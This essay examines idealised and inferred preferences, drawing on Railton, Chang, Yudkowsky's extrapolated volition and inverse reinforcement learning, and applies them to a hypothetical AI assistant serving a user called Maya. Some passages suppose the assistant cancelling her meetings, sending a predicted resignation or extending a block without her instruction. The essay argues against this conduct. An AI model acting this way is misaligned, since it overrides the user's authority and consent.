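In a 1986 essay, the philosopher Peter Railton defines what is good for a person, A, by imagining an idealized version of him, A+. A+ is A with complete knowledge of himself and his circumstances, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and flawless reasoning about how to reach his ends. For Railton, what is good for A is what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to find himself in A's position. What A+ wants for himself doesn't matter much, because he doesn't need things that could help A, such as a map or a second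 opinion.

Railton gives the example of Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't know that he is dehydrated. Lonnie-Plus, an improved version of him, knows this and knows that milk would make him worse. He also knows that Lonnie has little desire for clear liquids, but would still want Lonnie to want them. Railton adds that clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of the facts behind Lonnie-Plus's opinion, including facts about Lonnie's body, his tastes and what the local shops sell, rather than because of the opinion itself. An AI system could in principle learn those facts without simulating an improved Lonnie.

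Lonnie can also learn by trial and error. He drinks the milk, feels worse, happens to drink some 7-Up, recovers, and after several trips comes to want clear drinks when he is ill. Because people's desires adjust through experience in this way, Railton expects them to judge their own interests better than third parties do, other things being equal. That condition fails if the third party has evidence about a person's good that the person lacks, which a blood test or a watch that detected Lonnie's dehydration would provide.

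On Railton's account, getting the drink would benefit Lonnie even before he wants it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is incompatible with a real desire theory, which counts only the satisfaction of desires people actually have. Anyone who thinks the drink would benefit him is relying on an objective list of things that are good for people whether or not they want them, and is using hypothetical desires only to find out what belongs on it. By that standard, an assistant that acted on preferences Maya would have if informed, but doesn't have, might do her good but would not be satisfying her preferences.

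### Comparing whole lives

Maya is choosing between two lives that would give her different tastes, friends and standards, whereas drinking milk wouldn't change who Lonnie is. An improved version of Maya would need to know what it is like to live each life.

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel doubts that a single mind could do this. If Maya-Plus lives through the lives one after another, each affects how she experiences the next. After a career running a company, she can't find out what it is like never to have thought of running one. If she instead forgets each life before starting the next and recovers all the memories at the end, she has the memories of several people who judged by different standards, and no obvious standard of her own for ranking their lives.

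Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, makes a similar point about choices between a religious and a secular life, or between developing one's intellect and one's empathy. Whichever a person picks, she will come to value some of what it contains. Rosati argues that an advisor who could fully appreciate both options would have to be so changeable that she would have no settled personality with which to prefer either. Norlin (1995), reviewing the article, replies that this shows such an advisor is hard to imagine, not impossible. Norlin also suggests a more modest theory, based only on what a person would want if she knew as much as she was capable of knowing. This theory would not need such a changeable advisor, but it would leave out whatever the person can't take in, perhaps including what the other life would be like.

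Murphy (1999) questions whether desire theorists need hypothetical desires at all. *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* departs further from the original idea, arguing that how good a life is for a person depends on how she feels about it while she is leading it, and that her preference between two lives doesn't determine which is better for her. If that is right, neither Maya's calendar nor her resolution to change settles whether she would be better off as someone who goes home for dinner. The best evidence might come from people like her who have already made the change, but they can report only on their own lives.

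### Why the actual person should listen

Rosati also argues that even if Maya-Plus exists and has a clear opinion, Maya might have no reason to care about it. To understand how Maya's bluntness hurts her friends, Maya-Plus may need an empathy that Maya lacks. Her wishes would then reflect concerns that Maya doesn't share. Norlin compares this to expecting someone who hates chocolate to order a chocolate pie because an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of her wants it.

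Railton's theory can handle the pie example, because his advisor considers what to want in the actual person's position, including that person's dislikes. Railton also thinks that most of us would hesitate to act on a desire if we learned that, knowing all the facts, we would want ourselves not to have it. He allows that this may be a fact about human psychology that neither reason nor logic requires. I doubt he needs more than this to show that the advice is worth hearing, but someone who hears it and remains unmoved hasn't necessarily made a mistake in reasoning.

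### Preferences that adapt to deprivation

In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster used it to explain *adaptive preferences*, which people adjust to what they can get without noticing or controlling the adjustment. He contrasted this with deliberately shaping one's wishes, as when an injured athlete sets out to care about coaching. If Maya's manager refused every request to leave early, and after a year she no longer liked family dinners much, Elster would suspect that her preferences had adapted in this way. A preference theory would then seem to count her as no worse off, and it would make lowering people's hopes an easy way to satisfy their preferences.

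Martha Nussbaum took up the problem in her work on women in India. She describes malnourished women without clean water who did not consider their conditions unhealthy until an outside programme gave them information. A defender of informed preferences can accept this example, since information changed the women's minds. Nussbaum also describes women who put up with violence or lower pay because they did not see themselves as having a right to anything else. Medical or economic facts alone might not change that. She concludes that societies should guarantee a list of central capabilities, such as bodily health and a say in politics, regardless of what people have learned to settle for.

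Serene Khader accepts that deprivation can distort preferences but warns against assuming that deprived people can't judge their own situation. A woman who gives her husband the larger share of the food may be doing so to keep his goodwill, because he pays her daughter's school fees. She may think the arrangement is outrageous, even if she appears to believe she deserves less. Khader advises development workers to be suspicious of a preference that conflicts with basic flourishing, and then to talk with the person who has it. They might learn that she already believes she deserves more and wants a different arrangement with her husband.

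That is good advice for anyone designing a system to correct adaptive preferences. Household data can show what share of the food a person gets, but mostly not why. Automatically discounting adaptive preferences would also affect the poor and the mistreated most, taking away some of what little say they have. Khader's approach still requires somebody to decide what basic flourishing includes, but it gives the people concerned a part in deciding how it applies to them.

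### Purified preferences

Behavioural economists arrived at idealised preferences in a different way, after finding that choices depend on details that seem irrelevant. In one experiment, students who could choose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Students who were given the mug and could sell it back valued it at $7.12, although both groups could leave with the same things. It seems irrational for the two figures to differ so much, but the difference doesn't show which one is wrong.

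Many economists respond with *preference purification*. They treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to reconstruct what a person would have chosen without them. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler, who made "nudges" popular, appeal to the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. In their best-known example, cafeteria customers tend to take whatever food is most prominent, and the director has to put something at the front. Sunstein and Thaler want her to arrange the food so that customers are better off by their own judgement.

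Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that this imagines a perfectly rational chooser trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have explained many of the supposed faults, but nobody has explained how the inner chooser would form a complete and consistent set of preferences. Their example is Joe, who picks cake or fruit depending on which is at the front of the counter. They then imagine a SuperReasoner, who has the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer and the self-control of Gandhi, but is otherwise the same as Joe. He knows what fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake, but nothing guarantees that these facts, together with his values, rank one above the other. If they don't, he still feels drawn to the food at the front, and he makes no error of reasoning by taking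 it.

If a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to make one up, and it would be odd to say that Joe had it all along. An assistant that reports Maya's "true" ranking after correcting for bias could also be making one up, except that the ranking would be the assistant's invention rather than Maya's.

When people correct inconsistent preferences, they may be deciding what to prefer rather than discovering what they already preferred. Many people prefer a certain $500,000 to a gamble with an 89% chance of $500,000, a 10% chance of $2.5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Offered an 11% chance of $500,000 or a 10% chance of $2.5 million, the same people often prefer the bigger prize. These two preferences are inconsistent under standard decision theory, but the theory doesn't determine which one to change. The statistician Leonard Savage found that he had both.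 He redescribed the gambles as draws from a hundred lottery tickets, reconsidered his preferences, and reversed the second choice. Infante and colleagues see nothing wrong with that, but they see no reason to think it was the only correct solution. Savage could settle the matter because the preferences were his, whereas software that reversed the choice for him would have needed some other justification.

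The critics accept that some choices are clear mistakes, presumably including a household's choice to buy identical electricity at a higher price. They also accept what they call regularisation, in which a professional makes a client's inconsistent answers consistent so that a decision model can use them, without claiming to have found what the client really prefers. An assistant that has to book something by six o'clock may have to do this, and it could tell the user that it has.

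Daniel Hausman, a philosopher who defends purification as a way of measuring welfare, replied that it needs no inner agent. A woman may care about her health, know that sugar binges damage it, and regret each one. We can say that she would prefer fruit if she were rational without supposing that a rational agent inside her already prefers it. A related defence defines purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes were consistent with one another, however she came by them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden acknowledge in *On the Econ within* (2016) that Hausman does not fully endorse the approach they criticise.

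His reply works for the binges because the woman's concern, knowledge and regret all support the same conclusion. We have no comparable guide to what a mug is worth. Maya's case falls between these two. She could make her attitudes consistent either by going home for dinner or by giving up her wish to be someone who does, and consistency alone gives her no reason to choose one over the other.

Robert Sugden proposes instead that we stop looking for the preferences behind choices. Under his *opportunity criterion*, it is good for people to be able to get whatever they happen to choose from a wide range of options, even if their choices are inconsistent. Collins, in *Robert Sugden’s The Community of Advantage*, describes this as part of an attempt to replace the utilitarian basis of economics with a contractarian one, based on arrangements that each person could accept from her own point of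 view. Sugden and his co-authors suggest thinking of citizens as principals and public officials as their agents. People who know that their choices depend on context might still want their agents to respect those choices, and Maya could reasonably want the same of her assistant.

The criterion is less helpful for deciding how to arrange the options. A video feed with a million items offers enormous opportunity, but the company still decides which ten viewers see first. Someone who thinks those ten are bad for viewers needs a theory of welfare to explain why.

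### Extrapolating what humanity wants

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, applied an idealising theory to the question of what goal a machine far more intelligent than people should have. He starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is for box A but his *volition* is for box B, and that a machine powerful enough to grant wishes should attend to volitions.

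Yudkowsky describes humanity's coherent extrapolated volition as what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. A machine would predict these wishes from knowledge of human minds and act where they agree. Railton's advisor works out what is good for one person, whereas Yudkowsky's procedure is meant to find a joint answer. It takes into account how strongly people hold a wish as well as how many hold it, and it lets the simulated people influence one another.

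Yudkowsky gives three measures of how far to trust the result. *Spread* is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, *muddle* is how far it contradicts itself, and *distance* is how hard it would be to explain to the person now. Fred would accept box B at once, so its distance is short. If the distance were long, his present self could not understand the wish. Yudkowsky proposes that distant wishes should have more power to prevent things than to bring them about, though later in the same essay he questions whether to build that rule in from the start. If the extrapolation becomes too chaotic, the machine should stop or call a programmer instead of guessing. The procedure is meant only as a beginning, since its first task is to work out what humanity would like to replace it with.

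*On the limits of idealized values* illustrates how strange an idealised self could seem to the actual person. Its author, Joe, imagines himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that serve ends present-day Joe has no concepts for, and says that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Joe can't tell whether Galaxy Joe has seen something precious or gone mad. On this kind of theory, there is no independent fact about value for either of them to check, because the idealised self's attitudes are supposed to make things valuable for Joe.

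The essay also argues that a person's own wishes can't easily select the right procedure. Yudkowsky wants the machine to extrapolate us as we wish it to, but our present wishes conflict and may be mistaken. If he means our idealised wishes instead, almost any procedure can produce wishes that approve of it, since a thoroughly brainwashed person will describe the brainwashing as seeing the light. The essay allows that most sensible procedures might give similar answers, which would make the choice matter less, but concludes that hypothetical selves can't tell a person what to value unless she chooses to let them.

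Yudkowsky considers having a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it, and asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. Many Americans in 1800 would have vetoed a country with interracial marriage. A veto for the living could preserve their worst errors, but without one, nobody alive has agreed to the result. Yudkowsky says he doesn't know whether a Last Judge is necessary, but that humanity would remain in charge of its own destiny because the volition is its own. That is true only if a machine acting on decisions people would have made counts as people being in charge.

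### Benefit and authority

Yudkowsky is much more cautious about extrapolation between friends. He writes that nobody should extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, and that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, Fred's disagreement is final. His reasons are that people extrapolate badly and are too fond of interfering for others' own good. Neither reason would apply to a better predictor without that fondness, so he thinks different precautions apply to machines. In his view, a genie that warned Fred and then granted him a fatal wish would not be helping him.

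The genie may well be right that granting the wish would not help, but that doesn't settle whether it may refuse or substitute a wish of its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. One could hold that very few lives are good for people, whatever they prefer, and also that nobody may interfere with anyone's choice of life. Even if an act would benefit Maya, we need a further premise to conclude that the assistant may do it without asking, such as the utilitarian one that the best outcome justifies the act, or that Maya has given permission.

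In economics, Hausman would use purified preferences to measure welfare, but he and Brynn Welch have reservations about nudging people towards them. They argue that a nudge reduces a person's control over her own evaluations and choices when it works by means other than rational persuasion, even if it leaves her better off.

A welfare theorist can try to reconcile benefit with authority by counting self-direction as part of a good life. Overriding Maya then makes her life worse in one respect, and an improved Maya might tell the assistant to leave the decision to the actual Maya. This would make conflicts between the two rarer. But a large enough gain elsewhere would still outweigh the harm of overriding her, and her right to answer her own invitations would depend on what the improved Maya happened to want. If Maya has authority over her invitations, the assistant should ask her even when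 overriding her would benefit her more overall, unless there is a special reason not to, such as an emergency.

In *What I Think, If Not Why*, Yudkowsky himself writes that his most painful memories are of people who thought they knew better and tried to do things on his behalf. He doesn't say that they were always wrong about what was good for him. Suppose the assistant cancels Maya's meetings one Friday and books her a train home without asking, because it predicts that she would want to go if she understood how ill her father is. She goes, and he dies the following week. She may always be grateful for those days and still tell the assistant never to do that again.

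## Whether predicting a decision can replace making it

Suppose Maya's assistant can predict her decisions without error. On Monday it predicts that she will decide on Friday to leave her firm, and it drafts a resignation letter with the reasons she will give. Maya has not yet made that decision. If the assistant sent the letter on Monday, her employer would receive an accurate forecast of her resignation, presented as if she had already resigned.

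If an AI can predict, word for word, the letter a person will decide to send on Friday, waiting for her decision can seem like a formality. The opposing view is that deciding is something a person does, and that even conclusive evidence of what she will decide does not mean she has decided it.

### Discovery and decision

Moran (2004), in *Precis of Authority and Estrangement*, distinguishes two kinds of question that people ask about their own minds. A *theoretical* question, such as "What was I about to do?", is about an intention that already exists, so the person discovers the answer. A *deliberative* question, such as "What am I going to do now?", has no answer until the person decides. Someone who says "I don't know what I want" might be trying to identify a buried wish, which is a theoretical question, or working out what is worth wanting, which is a deliberative one.

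When Maya deliberates, she mostly thinks about the world. If someone asks whether she believes it will rain, she looks at the sky, not at her record of beliefs about rain. Similarly, she considers whether she will resign by thinking about her savings, her father and the work itself. The assistant's forecast is evidence about Maya, so it answers the theoretical question of what she will do. If she also let it answer the deliberative question of what to do, she would be treating her own decision as a bystander would.

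Moran borrows Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop but knows that his history suggests he will soon gamble again. He can't rely on his resolution as he would on a locked door, because it holds only as long as he stands by it. If he tells his wife that he may well relapse and that she can judge the odds as well as he can, he is avoiding the question of whether to keep his resolution, which only he can answer. Ignoring his history would also be evasive, and a sensible gambler will use the forecast to choose a route home that avoids the casino.

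Critics think Moran makes people out to be more intellectual than they are. Maya may learn what she wants by imagining herself turning down a new job and noticing that she feels relieved, which is closer to reading evidence than to weighing reasons. The philosopher Derek Baker takes a view between these two, arguing that a person's judgement about what she wants most sometimes makes itself true by helping to determine what she wants. If so, an assistant that tells Maya she wants to leave could help cause her to want that, and its prediction would then be accurate partly because she heard it.

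### Instructions as acts

The difference between evidence of what someone wants and a decision they make is easiest to see when the decision has legal effects. If Maya's diaries show that she adores her brother, a reader may infer that she would like him to have her flat. But when she signs a will leaving it to him, she makes him the person who will inherit it when she dies, unless she changes the will.

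Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock claim that advance directives, in which people set out the medical treatment they want if they later become unable to decide, are "performative, not merely evidentiary". A performative statement does something, as a promise or a bet does. For Buchanan and Brock, a competent patient's informed choice is likewise an act of will and carries more moral weight than indirect evidence of what she prefers. Funer and Hempeler (2026) quote their claim in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* to argue against relying on software that predicts patients' preferences when patients could state their wishes in advance.

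Funer and Hempeler also see a reason to follow a directive in the direct evidence it gives of a preference the patient formed. That reason weakens as prediction improves. If Maya signed a directive twenty years ago and has said very different things since, a good model of her recent messages might be better evidence of what she would choose now. The other reason doesn't depend on accuracy, because even a more accurate forecast of her wishes wouldn't be something she had done.

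The document has less claim to be her decision, though, if someone pressured her into signing it or misinformed her. Her words may also be too vague to apply to the case. An inference can then help to interpret them without replacing them, much as a court uses letters to work out which of two nephews called Daniel a will refers to.

### Options on a par

Forecasting Maya's resignation meant assuming that she already had a settled ranking of her options. In some choices, a person may have no such ranking until she chooses. In *Hard Choices*, Chang (2017) argues that this can happen even when she has all the information she needs.

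Chang's simplest example is a choice between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where all that matters is which tastes better to you now. You taste both and judge neither better. Adding whipped cream would make the pie better. If the plain pie and the sorbet were equally good, the pie with cream would also be better than the sorbet. But you may reasonably judge that it isn't, so the plain pie and the sorbet weren't equal. Chang calls this the small improvement argument, and calls the relation between the two desserts *parity*. Two options are on a par when they are comparable and roughly as good as each other overall, but different enough in kind that neither is better and they aren't equal. Careers, cities and marriages may be like this. A slightly higher salary often doesn't settle a choice between two jobs, though it would if they were exactly tied.

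Some philosophers deny that two options can be on a par, and think hard choices involve ignorance, vague terms or values that can't be compared at all. If the problem is ignorance, then one option is better or the two are equal, and a good enough system might find out which. Chang replies that people can't easily be ignorant of how two desserts taste to them. This reply is less convincing for careers, because there is a lot people don't know about them, but more information might still leave two careers on a par.

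Chang argues that a person in this position can *commit*. She puts herself behind some feature of one option, such as the intellectual excitement of philosophy, and so gives herself a new reason to choose it. She can also *drift*, as Chang thinks many law students do, by taking the easiest path or the one that pleases her parents. Chang considers both responses rational.

If this is right, even a perfect forecast is a poor substitute for the decision. Suppose Maya has job offers from a hospital in her home town and a laboratory abroad, the two are on a par, and the assistant correctly predicts that she will commit to being near her family. Until she does, she has no more reason to take the hospital job than the other, so an assistant that accepted it for her would be acting on a reason she had not yet created. Even if nobody can create reasons by willing them, and Maya will simply pick a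 job and justify it afterwards, the assistant's accuracy would give it no special claim to choose, since tossing a coin would be as good a way to pick as following the forecast.

Hard choices are also difficult to detect. In *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, Villiger (2026) imagines someone for whom tennis and football are on a par. If she commits to tennis, she will keep choosing it, and a system that learns from her behaviour would infer that she had always preferred it. If she drifts, she may play football next week, and the system would infer that she is indifferent. Either way, it would overlook a point at which she could have become the author of her choice. Villiger suggests programming systems to flag a possible hard choice when the values at stake differ in kind, neither dominates, and the data fits several explanations equally well. Wang (2025) is more pessimistic about current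 designs, and argues in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that agents built to optimise several objectives can't identify such options and that putting a human in the loop is often not enough.

Villiger thinks AI can help people commit. Someone torn between medicine and philosophy might talk it over with a chatbot and realise that she wants to be a person who takes responsibility for others. She might also find that reason in the chatbot's text and adopt it. But she can't commit to medicine merely because the chatbot recommended it. In practice, it may be hard to tell whether she has adopted a reason or just followed the recommendation, since a well-worded reason is easy to adopt. One rough check is whether she would still stand by the reason after forgetting where she read it.

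### Choices that change the chooser

L. A. Paul's *transformative choices* raise a different problem. Villiger explains it with Paul's best-known example, becoming a parent. People can't know what parenthood will be like for them until they have a child, so they can't say beforehand how much they will value it. Parenthood may also change what they value, so that someone who loved parties comes to prefer evenings at home. Under standard decision theory, people should choose the option with the highest expected value, but they can't work out which option that is if they don't know how much they would value one of the outcomes.

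Solving this problem by asking parents, or by having an AI system learn from millions of them, would require data that Villiger doubts exists. In decision theory, the numbers that measure value have no natural zero or unit, so comparing two people's numbers is like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. That conversion requires two points that both scales share, such as the freezing and boiling points of water, and no such points link one person's values to another's. Ratings from "extremely unliked" to "extremely liked" are easier to collect, but people may understand the words differently, and how much they like an outcome is only part of its value to them.

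Even with personal data, the assistant has to generalise from other people. It may know how many baby videos Maya watches, but this predicts how she would value parenthood only if combined with a generalisation, such as that people who watch more of them enjoy parenthood more. Villiger concludes that a prediction based on Maya's own values won't be about parenthood, so a prediction about parenthood has to draw on other people's values. This seems too strict a reason to reject such predictions altogether. People sensibly rely on how a drug affected others, and if forecasts about parenthood proved accurate, it would be odd to ignore them because they were based on other people's experience.

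That objection does not affect Villiger's other argument. Suppose the assistant correctly predicts that Maya would be unhappy with parenthood by her present standards but delighted with it by the standards she would acquire as a parent. She still has to decide how much those future standards should count now, and no further prediction settles that. Talking to a simulation of herself as a parent might make that future self feel less foreign, but Villiger sees no reason to expect it to help more than talking to a real parent who used to be like her.

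### Aspiration and the anchoring problem

Maya can also set out to acquire a value deliberately. Agnes Callard calls this *aspiration*. Someone who wants to learn to love classical music goes to concerts before she can appreciate them, for reasons she only partly grasps. Her reasons have one side that makes sense to her now and another that only the person she hopes to become will fully see. A teacher can help, but can't "implant a love of music", in a phrase of Callard's that Lang (2025) quotes in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*

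Maya's wish to become someone who goes home for dinner may be an aspiration of this kind. For the first few months she might be bored at the table, check her phone and leave early. An assistant that inferred her preferences from this behavior would conclude that she dislikes family dinners. Even if she does, that might be a bad reason to stop putting them in her calendar.

Lang imagines an adviser designed for such people. It keeps one model of the user as she is and another of the person she wants to be, and gives advice meant to narrow the gap. Suppose a lapsed vegetarian asks whether to eat the meat her host has cooked. The adviser reminds her that she wants to give up meat, and she answers that this isn't who she is. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, or she may have changed her mind, or she may be making excuses because the food smells good. Lang calls the difficulty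 of choosing a reference point the *anchoring problem*. An adviser that "drops anchor" and holds her to the values she began with may block a real change, while one that "chases the horizon" and follows whatever values or aspirations she has at the moment may indulge every lapse.

Lang's solution is *co-reasoning*. The adviser asks what has changed, points out inconsistencies, and expects a better explanation for a sudden reversal than for a small adjustment. If the conversation settles nothing, the adviser leaves its models unchanged and waits. The philosopher Matthieu Queloz had objected that a personalised system tries to predict what the person must decide for herself. Lang accepts this as an objection to advisers that dictate, but thinks an adviser that reasons with its user leaves the decision to her.

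Lang says that the adviser neither vetoes nor coerces, but its user may find that hard to believe if she has to convince it that she has changed. If it also books her meals, its refusal to revise its model of her has practical effects. Separating the adviser's predictions from its actions would help. If she asked for steak, it could still expect her to regret it, tell her so once, and order it. Her explanation might then affect its forecast, but it would follow her instruction whether or not it agreed.

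### The case for handing decisions over

People who value their independence often let others decide things for them, as when an accountant chooses their tax reliefs or a friend chooses a restaurant. Maya may tell her assistant to accept or decline routine invitations because she would rather spend her evenings on something else. Insisting that she decide each one herself, for the sake of her autonomy, would overrule a decision she has made about how to live.

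In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz argued that the normal way to justify authority over someone is to show that she will act better on the reasons she already has by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. For example, a hiker who wants to get down a mountain alive does well to obey her guide. Weighing the guide's instructions against her own view of the snow would defeat the purpose of having a guide. If the assistant is reliably better than Maya at fitting journeys around her meetings, she has the same kind of reason to let it choose her journeys.

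Raz also recognised that in some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide correctly. His argument assumes that there are reasons for the authority to follow. If two careers are on a par, the reasons Maya already has don't favour either one, so the assistant can't follow them better than she does. If a choice would change her standards, it is unclear whether its success should be judged by her old standards or her new ones.

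Habit also raises doubt about how much deciding self-government requires. Maya doesn't deliberate about which side of the bed to get out of or whether to have coffee. If a purpose were hers only when she had made up her mind about it, very little of her day would be her own. *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (Koralus, 2025) gives the example of a person who stocks his fridge with care and then eats whatever is in it. His quick choices are sound because he would stand by them if asked about his health or the trouble of going shopping. If the fridge were full of cake and champagne, he would choose just as easily, but he wouldn't stand by those choices. An assistant that reorders Maya's usual coffee is much like the well-stocked fridge, but she needs to be able to interrupt the habit when she has reason to.

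Predictions can also help people who do want to deliberate. In what Villiger calls easy choices, where a person could in principle rank the options, a forecast saves time and can improve the result. Nobody can compare every film on Netflix, and it is rational to take a good recommendation when searching further isn't worth the time. People can also learn something awkward about themselves from a forecast. If the assistant points out that Maya has regretted most of the weekends she agreed to work, she has a reason to think again before agreeing to another. Villiger, following Nathaniel Sharadin, warns that a recommender can become more accurate by changing people's tastes to fit its predictions. People often come to like what they see repeatedly, so a mediocre prediction of someone's taste can become accurate after they have watched enough of the recommended films.

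### Steering by prediction at scale

Koralus accepts that modern life presents people with more decisions than they can handle and that they will need AI agents to cope. He fears that the agents will increasingly settle people's priorities too, in a kind of "autocomplete for life". He compares this with the nudges that Sunstein and Thaler popularized, such as enrolling employees in a pension unless they opt out. Unlike a pension default, an assistant could influence almost every decision a person makes.

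An AI assistant could also influence each person differently. Everyone can see a warning label on a bottle of cola and argue about it, but if each customer receives a different message, they have no shared experience to complain about. Koralus also worries about learning, because an assistant rules out options based on some model of the world, and people will rarely find out whether those options would have been good. Drawing on Chang, he argues that people partly discover their values by making decisions, so a system that makes or frames too many decisions for its users may narrow what they are able to want.

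How serious this is depends partly on how well such steering works. Koralus acknowledges that some researchers, after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive results, find no evidence that nudges work. An agent that has detailed information about its user and talks to her every day may be more persuasive than a pension form, but that claim needs its own evidence. The concern about learning depends less on persuasion, because an assistant can keep an option from someone by never mentioning it.

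Koralus wants agents that support inquiry instead. He observes that a question can change someone's mind without making the new view any less her own. Suppose a student thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. Her tutor asks about a man who looks at a stopped watch just when it happens to show the right time. She concludes that the man doesn't know the time, and gives up her theory. Although the tutor raised the question, the student changed her view through her own judgement. Koralus says that people aim for judgements that would stay the same across an appropriate range of questions, and that an agent should help them reach such judgements without exhausting them. A banner showing today's most popular restaurant fails to meet this standard if it makes a hurried customer abandon a sensible order for fear of missing out.

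Koralus acknowledges that a tutor also has influence, because the tutor's own opinions guide which questions come up. A company could steer Maya effectively by asking only about her career. He therefore wants users to own and control their agents, choose whose questions the agents draw on, and be able to prevent unauthorised changes. His test also leaves a role for prediction, since a judgement can pass it before anyone has asked the questions. A forecast that Maya's coffee order would hold up under all of them is a good reason to leave the habit alone, but if she hasn't made a decision about her career, predicting it doesn't mean she has made it.

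### When delegation remains self-government

If Maya may hand over decisions, she has to do so herself. An assistant might correctly predict that she would let it manage her invitations if it asked. But if that prediction counted as permission, the assistant could give itself any power she would probably grant, without her ever authorising it. She doesn't need to approve each action, but each one has to be covered by an instruction she actually gave, and she must have understood roughly what she was handing over.

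The scope of the instruction also matters. Tech Policy Press' *Should We Leave It to AI to Make Our Hard Choices?* argues that whether to delegate a decision depends on the structure of the choice and the values at stake, not on how high the stakes are. Landing an aircraft in fog is a matter of life and death, and passengers rightly leave it to whoever or whatever does it best. Chang observes that a haircut can be a hard choice, and someone may care a good deal about making it herself. Permission to handle routine invitations therefore shouldn't extend to one from an estranged sister, even if the assistant can easily predict the reply. Chang acknowledged in the New Statesman that people could safely outsource many decisions to machines designed to respect these features of human values, but she told Cherwell (2026) that machines can't exercise the power of commitment on a person's behalf.

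Maya also needs to be able to contest what the assistant does, so it has to tell her what it did and why, early enough for her to change it. An accurate list of the forty dinners it declined would be nearly useless to her at the end of the month. She may contest a refusal even when the prediction behind it was right.

Finally, Maya must be able to take back the power she gave the assistant. Chang thinks people can undo their commitments, even a moment after making them, and it would be strange if an instruction to software bound Maya more tightly. Lang rules out giving an adviser dictatorial control, by analogy with Mill's argument that nobody can freely sell himself into slavery. The difficult cases involve people who want protection from their own later choices. The gambler might ask his assistant to block transfers to casinos and to wait a day before obeying any order to lift the block.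 That delay can be part of governing himself if he chose it, knows how long it lasts, and can end the arrangement once the day has passed. It is no longer part of governing himself if the assistant extends the block because it predicts that he will be grateful later.

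## Formal results on learning preferences from behaviour

An assistant can forecast Maya's choices without knowing what she is trying to achieve, but it needs to know this to act for her, because it will meet situations she has never faced and may be able to get her more of what she wants than she gets for herself. Several mathematical results concern how much a person's actions can reveal about her goals. The best known is discouraging, and it holds even for a system that can already predict everything she will do.

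### The Boltzmann model

Researchers in machine learning most often connect choices with preferences through the Boltzmann model, named after a formula in statistical physics:

P(c) ∝ exp(βU(c))

P(c) is the probability that a person chooses option c. U(c) is the option's utility, a number for how much she wants it, or its average utility if the outcome is uncertain. The exponential function, exp, turns that number into a positive one that grows quickly as utility rises. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so dividing an option's figure by the total for all the options gives its probability. The parameter β (beta) measures how reliably the person chooses what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that it ranges from zero, where she chooses completely at random, to infinity, where she always chooses the best option.

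Suppose a meeting has a utility of 1 for Maya, a family dinner has a utility of 0, and β is 1. Since exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(0) is 1, she chooses the meeting with probability 2.72/3.72, or about 73%. Developers who train reward models on human ratings commonly use the same formula, with two candidate answers in place of the meeting and the dinner.

An observer has to work backwards from the 73%, and very different numbers produce it:

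| β | Utility of meeting | Utility of dinner | Chance of meeting | What Maya wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 73% | The meeting |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 73% | The meeting, by a smaller margin, though she chooses more reliably |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 73% | The dinner, though she tends to choose against her own wishes |

The probability depends only on β multiplied by the gap in utility. Doubling β and halving the gap is fairly harmless, because Maya still ranks the meeting first. It matters mainly for comparing how strongly two people want things. But if β is −1 and the gap is reversed, Maya prefers the alternative, and an assistant that books meetings for her is acting against her preferences. Watching more evenings wouldn't help, because all three sets of numbers predict the same choices.

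Researchers avoid this by not allowing β to be negative. That assumption is sensible for Maya, but they make it before seeing any data about her.

Even with a positive β, the model treats mistakes as random. If Maya always underestimates how long meetings run, the system will count each week's repeat of that mistake as further evidence that she likes long meetings. The formula also implies that the relative odds of two options never depend on what else is available. If a colleague sends a duplicate invitation to the same meeting, the predicted chance that Maya goes to dinner falls from 27% to 16%, although nothing she cares about has changed.

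The methods can still work well in practice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites their success in learning from expert demonstrations to guide self-driving cars on unfamiliar roads. It also cites a proof that what a system learns in sufficiently different environments can carry over to a new one, even if the data don't fully determine the reward function. But the assumption that people are competent is nearly true of expert drivers, who mostly do what they are trying to do, and it is much less clear that Maya is competent at living the life she wants.

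### Separating goals from reasoning

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) assume that an observer already knows a person's *policy*, the complete rule for what she does in every situation, so it can learn nothing more by watching her. The observer then tries to explain the policy by combining a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, with a *planner*, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her skill, biases and bad habits.

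Their first result is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The one-line proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces exactly what Maya does. We can pair this planner with a love of work, family or stamp collecting, and it will predict her behaviour perfectly in every case. So we cannot rule out any goal from her behaviour alone unless we restrict what her planner could be like.

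Researchers already knew of other ambiguities, but these are less serious. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which choices are best, and observing a perfectly rational person in enough different environments resolves much of the remaining ambiguity. But an irrational person may be irrational in the same way in every environment, so observing her in more of them may not separate her preferences from her irrationality.

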